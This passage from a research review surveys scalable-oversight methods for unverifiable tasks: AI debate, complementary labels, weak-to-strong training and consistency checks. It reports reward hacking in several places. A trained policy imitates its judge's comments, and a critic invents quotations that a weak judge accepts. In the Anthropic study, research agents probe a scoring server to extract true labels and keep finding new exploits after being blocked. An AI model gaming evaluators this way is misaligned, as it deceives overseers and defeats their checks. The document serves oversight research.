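4. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the arguments, then labels the solution correct or incorrect.

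The main comparison was with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Programs could check every solution, so the researchers knew which labels were right. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

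| Debating model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | How often the judge checked the solution itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
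| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The last column covers only correct verdicts, and for code the researchers reviewed a sample. The changes for the bottom two pairings are within the noise. A simpler prompt reduced the first pairing's gain to 7.3 points, so the size of the benefit depends partly on the prompt's wording.

Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judge passed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions it failed hardly changed. Passing fewer wrong solutions helps training more than failing fewer right ones, because passing a wrong solution rewards the policy for the mistake.

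Elasky and colleagues found that in the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had written. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the successful ones also used the most capable models. The critic's opening message accounted for almost all of the benefit. Leaving out the later arguments changed at most 6% of verdicts, so a developer could get most of the gain from a single critique.

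In the successful pairings, the judges' macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critics', so a developer who trusted the critic could have used it as the judge and got similar results. Debate is more valuable when nobody fully trusts the stronger model, but in this experiment nobody had trained the critics to win.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to write both solutions to mathematics problems and critiques of those solutions. A weaker Gemini model acted as the judge. If six of its eight votes favoured the solution, the solution received a reward of 0.75 and the critique 0.25. The judge never saw an answer key during training.

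Without a critic, the policy soon learned to exploit the judge, for example by adding text that imitated the judge's comments. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because on an unverifiable task a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

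These results required limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every debate. Even with the limits, it learned to quibble over the wording of problems, despite instructions to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them as real. Letting the policy reply made the weakened judge more reliable, which suggests that rebuttals can help in training even though they added nothing in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues.

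People can judge debates too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had non-experts choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, still only a little better than guessing. Advice from a single AI, which argued for the false statement half the time, did not help. Weaker AI judges had mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance.

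*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, also found that people were more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser, who sometimes made them more confident in a wrong answer. But *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that persuasive style moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it, whether or not that side was right.

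Debate replaces most human labels, but developers still need some to check whether it works, because measuring whether a critic is better than a judge requires trusted verdicts on the same outputs. On an unverifiable task, a developer could instead plant a flaw in a research plan and see whether the critic finds it. *Tampered ML* (2026) used pairs of machine-learning research proposals that differed by one planted flaw, and leading models missed many of the flaws. They also favoured specific, conventional-looking design features even when those contained the flaw. A critic that does well at coding may therefore be of little help to a judge of research plans. Planted flaws are also a limited test because they include only mistakes that somebody thought of.

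### Labels that rule answers out

Some problems span several fields, so no single expert can say which answer is right, but a specialist may be able to say that one answer is wrong. A cardiologist might know that a patient's illness is not a heart condition without knowing what it is. Statisticians call such a judgement a complementary label. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from these labels.

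Their method applies to multiple-choice questions with *K* options, one of which is right, and needs one specialist for each option. For each question, the developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's option is the answer. "Yes" gives an ordinary label and "no" gives a complementary one. If *q* is the share of "no" questions on which the model avoided the option that the specialist ruled out, the estimated accuracy is

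$$\hat A = (K-1)\,q-(K-2)$$

Suppose a model diagnoses 400 patients by choosing among four kinds of disease, and for each patient a specialist in one kind says whether the patient has it. The specialists say yes for about 100 patients and no for about 300. The model named the ruled-out disease for 30 of those 300 patients, so *q*, the share for whom it named a different disease, is 0.90, and its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.90 − 2, or 70%. When the model is wrong, the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of the three wrong options, so the 30 detected errors represent about 90 errors among the 300 patients.

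Because two-thirds of the errors are invisible, this estimate is less precise than one from ordinary labels. If *A* is the true accuracy and *n* is the number of complementary labels, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat A)=\frac{(A+K-2)(1-A)}{n}$$

A developer needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* complementary labels, or about 3.9 in the example, to match the precision of one ordinary label. In one of the tests by Yin and colleagues, a model choosing a company's industry from 16 options was right only about a fifth of the time, so matching one ordinary label took roughly 70 complementary ones.

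In the example, the 300 "no" answers alone give a margin of error of about 10 points, and adding the 100 "yes" answers reduces it to 6.7 points. About 178 ordinary labels would give the same margin. The developer could get about that many from 400 questions by asking the four specialists about each patient in turn until the answer was clear, which takes 2.25 questions on average. The complementary method therefore saves no questions here, but it does better when the model's accuracy is above 70%. At 90%, the 400 answers are as informative as about 193 ordinary labels. The method's main advantage is that nobody has to pass a case from one specialist to the next.

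In their experiments, Yin and colleagues simulated the specialists' answers from the answer keys of existing benchmarks, so every "no" was correct. Estimates that combined both kinds of label came close to the models' measured accuracy. The researchers also used the estimates to choose between AI agent designs, and the chosen designs outperformed hand-made ones.

Real specialists would make mistakes. Suppose the specialists in the example wrongly say no for 10% of the patients who do have a disease in their field, and that these mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The model would then appear to be 64% accurate instead of 70%. If nobody knows the right diagnosis, the developer can't tell that this has happened.

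Open-ended work has no fixed list of options, so the formula doesn't apply, but specialists can still veto what they know to be wrong. If a statistician, a biologist and an engineer between them find fatal errors in 35 of 100 research plans, then at most 65 are sound, provided the vetoes are right. The other 65 may still contain errors that these three people don't know how to find.

The same limit applies to automatic checks of format, domain rules or consistency between steps. Failing such a check is evidence that a solution is wrong, but passing shows only that the check found none of the faults it covers (*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, 2026).

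### Training a strong model on weak or easy labels

A strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels can sometimes become more accurate than the supervisor, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. They usually study it with a small language model in place of the human supervisor, so that they can compare the results with the right answers. They measure success by the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the strong model only matches its supervisor's accuracy and 1 if it matches the accuracy it would reach with true labels.

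Whether weak-to-strong training can work depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. A student can't learn to predict random mistakes, so it may learn the correct pattern behind the labels. But if the teacher approves every confident argument, including wrong ones, a capable student may learn to do the same. The training can succeed only if the truth is easier for the student to learn than the teacher's systematic errors.

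In 2026, researchers at Anthropic tested whether AI agents could find better training methods (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer one with 4 billion. On a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 within five days. The agents worked 800 hours in total, cost about $18,000, and could invent methods instead of tuning existing ones.

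One of the agents' methods, which recovered 0.93, looked for a pattern in the student's internal activity that separated good answers from bad ones. It gave more weight to training examples where this pattern agreed with the teacher's label, then adjusted the student to give confident verdicts that didn't change when the two answers were swapped. Another method kept the half of the training examples whose weak labels best matched how the student already grouped similar examples. Both methods relied on the student's internal activity already distinguishing better answers from worse ones fairly well.

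The agents had no true labels to train on, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked. Each time, the server returned the share of the gap recovered, calculated from the true labels. This feedback guided their search but also let them cheat. Some agents changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the right label. Others trained with many random settings and kept whichever scored best. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, and on mathematics problems they found that the most common answer was often right. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them.

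Wen, Qiu and colleagues then tried two of the methods on mathematics and coding problems that had not been used in the search. Both worked on mathematics, but only one worked on code. They also tried one of the better methods, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original test, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that they drew out the larger model's knowledge poorly, because they tried only one simple way of asking for its preferences. The result of 0.97 shows that agents can optimise a measurable target very well, but there is little evidence so far that their methods work at production scale.

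Some other weak supervision methods depend on known answers more directly. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticises a strong model's answers, and the strong model revises them. The researchers keep a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful. Training therefore requires known answers, even though the weak critic doesn't need them.

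In a related approach, easy-to-hard generalisation, people label problems that are easy enough for them to judge. A developer trains an evaluator on those labels and then uses it on harder problems. Yin and colleagues note that this relies on solutions being easier to evaluate than to produce. The evaluator must also have learned what makes a solution correct, not just what correct solutions to easy problems look like.

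Testing the evaluator on somewhat harder problems is a sensible check, but it can miss shortcuts. In the Anthropic study, the coding methods were trained on easy to medium problems and tested partly on harder ones. The agents' shortcuts also worked on the harder problems because both sets contained the same accidental patterns.

On an unverifiable task, nobody can calculate the performance gap recovered, because measuring accuracy requires true labels. Agents searching for a better method would have to optimise some other score, such as agreement with experts. They would probably find ways to exploit that score as well, and the researchers would have no true labels with which to detect this.

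### Consistency checks

Some errors show up without any labels, because a model's answers contradict each other. ACCoRD, the part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index that tests consistency, looks for contradictions of this kind. Cooper and colleagues ask a model for the probability of a claim *A*, and ask a separate copy of the same model for the probability that *A* and another claim *B* are both true. Two claims can't be more likely to be true together than one of them alone, so consistent answers must satisfy

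$$P(A)\ge P(A\text{ and }B)$$

Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that machines will ever be conscious, and a 40% chance that they will be conscious and deserve legal rights. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, so at least one of these figures is wrong, and the two errors must add up to at least 10 percentage points. We can tell this without knowing what consciousness is or what the right probabilities are.

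This gives a lower limit on error, as disagreement between two raters does, but no upper limit. A model that answered 90% and 80% would pass the test even if the correct answers were 5% and 1%. Cooper and colleagues therefore treat inconsistency on a set of questions as a reason not to trust the model's reasoning about them. They also treat widespread inconsistency as a sign of weak conceptual reasoning.

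People still have to check that each test is fair. Language models wrote nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, and an automatic process screened them. Cooper and colleagues personally checked and approved 567, about 4%, and only those count towards the index. Checking a constraint takes much less judgement than answering the underlying questions. For example, a person can confirm that the two probabilities must satisfy the rule without having a view on machine consciousness.

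Another method tests whether a model applies a concept in the same way when writing and when judging. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) asks a model to write something that meets a criterion, then asks it in a new conversation whether the text meets that criterion. If the model writes an argument meant to be circular and later says it isn't circular, it made a mistake in one of the two steps, but the check doesn't show which. A model that misunderstands "circular" in the same way both times will pass.

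Consistency becomes less informative once a developer trains a model for it. The model can satisfy the probability rule by answering 50% to everything, and it can make its writing and judging agree by approving all its own work. These checks are most useful for finding outputs for an expert to review, especially if the developer keeps some of the constraints out of training.

### What the step to unverifiable tasks assumes

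Each method replaces the right answer with an assumption about people, models or the problem.

| Method | What people supply | Assumption in place of ground truth | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted rating | Verdicts on the outputs the AI is unsure about | People can tell good evidence from misleading evidence | Fact-checking with trusted labels |
| Debate | Trusted labels to test the critic and judge, and sometimes the verdicts | True objections persuade the judge more often than false ones | Code, puzzles, mathematics and factual claims |
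| Complementary labels | A yes or no from one specialist per question | One listed option is right, and specialists know their own fields | Simulated specialists on benchmarks with answer keys |
| Weak-to-strong training | Imperfect labels | The truth is easier for the student to learn than the teacher's errors | Chatbot preferences, mathematics and code |
| Easy-to-hard training | Labels on easier problems | What makes an easy solution right also makes a hard one right | Problems with known answers |
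| Consistency checks | Approval of the rules | None, because consistency can't establish truth | Contested questions without answer keys |

Consistency checks already work on unverifiable questions because they test only whether answers are consistent with each other. Researchers tested the other methods mostly on tasks where they could count the errors, and in several cases used those counts to make the method work. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% confidence threshold because it gave nearly the highest accuracy, and the Anthropic agents searched for whatever raised a score based on true labels. The chatbot preferences in the Anthropic study are partly an exception, since the "true" labels there were people's choices.

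Applying a method to an unverifiable task assumes that errors there behave as they did in the tests. This could easily be false for debate. A false step in a mathematical proof leads to a contradiction that a critic can point to. But when debaters disagree over whether experiments show that an AI system is safe, both sides may have plausible arguments, and the judge may have nothing to check them against. Kenton and colleagues raise this concern about their own result and call transfer to such tasks the most critical open question.

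Researchers can test part of this step with sandwiching, in which people with little expertise use an AI-assisted method and experts who did not take part assess how well they did. For example, philosophy students could rate the 52 critiques that Cooper and colleagues' raters discussed at length. Some students would read a debate about each critique first, and others would work alone. If debate brought students' ratings closer to the experts' final averages, that would be better evidence that debate helps in philosophy than another result on code.

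It would still assume that a method which helps novices agree with experts would also help experts get closer to the truth. This assumption can fail if the experts share a mistake. In 1880, a debate that convinced students there was no luminiferous aether would have moved them away from the leading physicists' view, so the debate would have counted as a failure in a sandwiching study.
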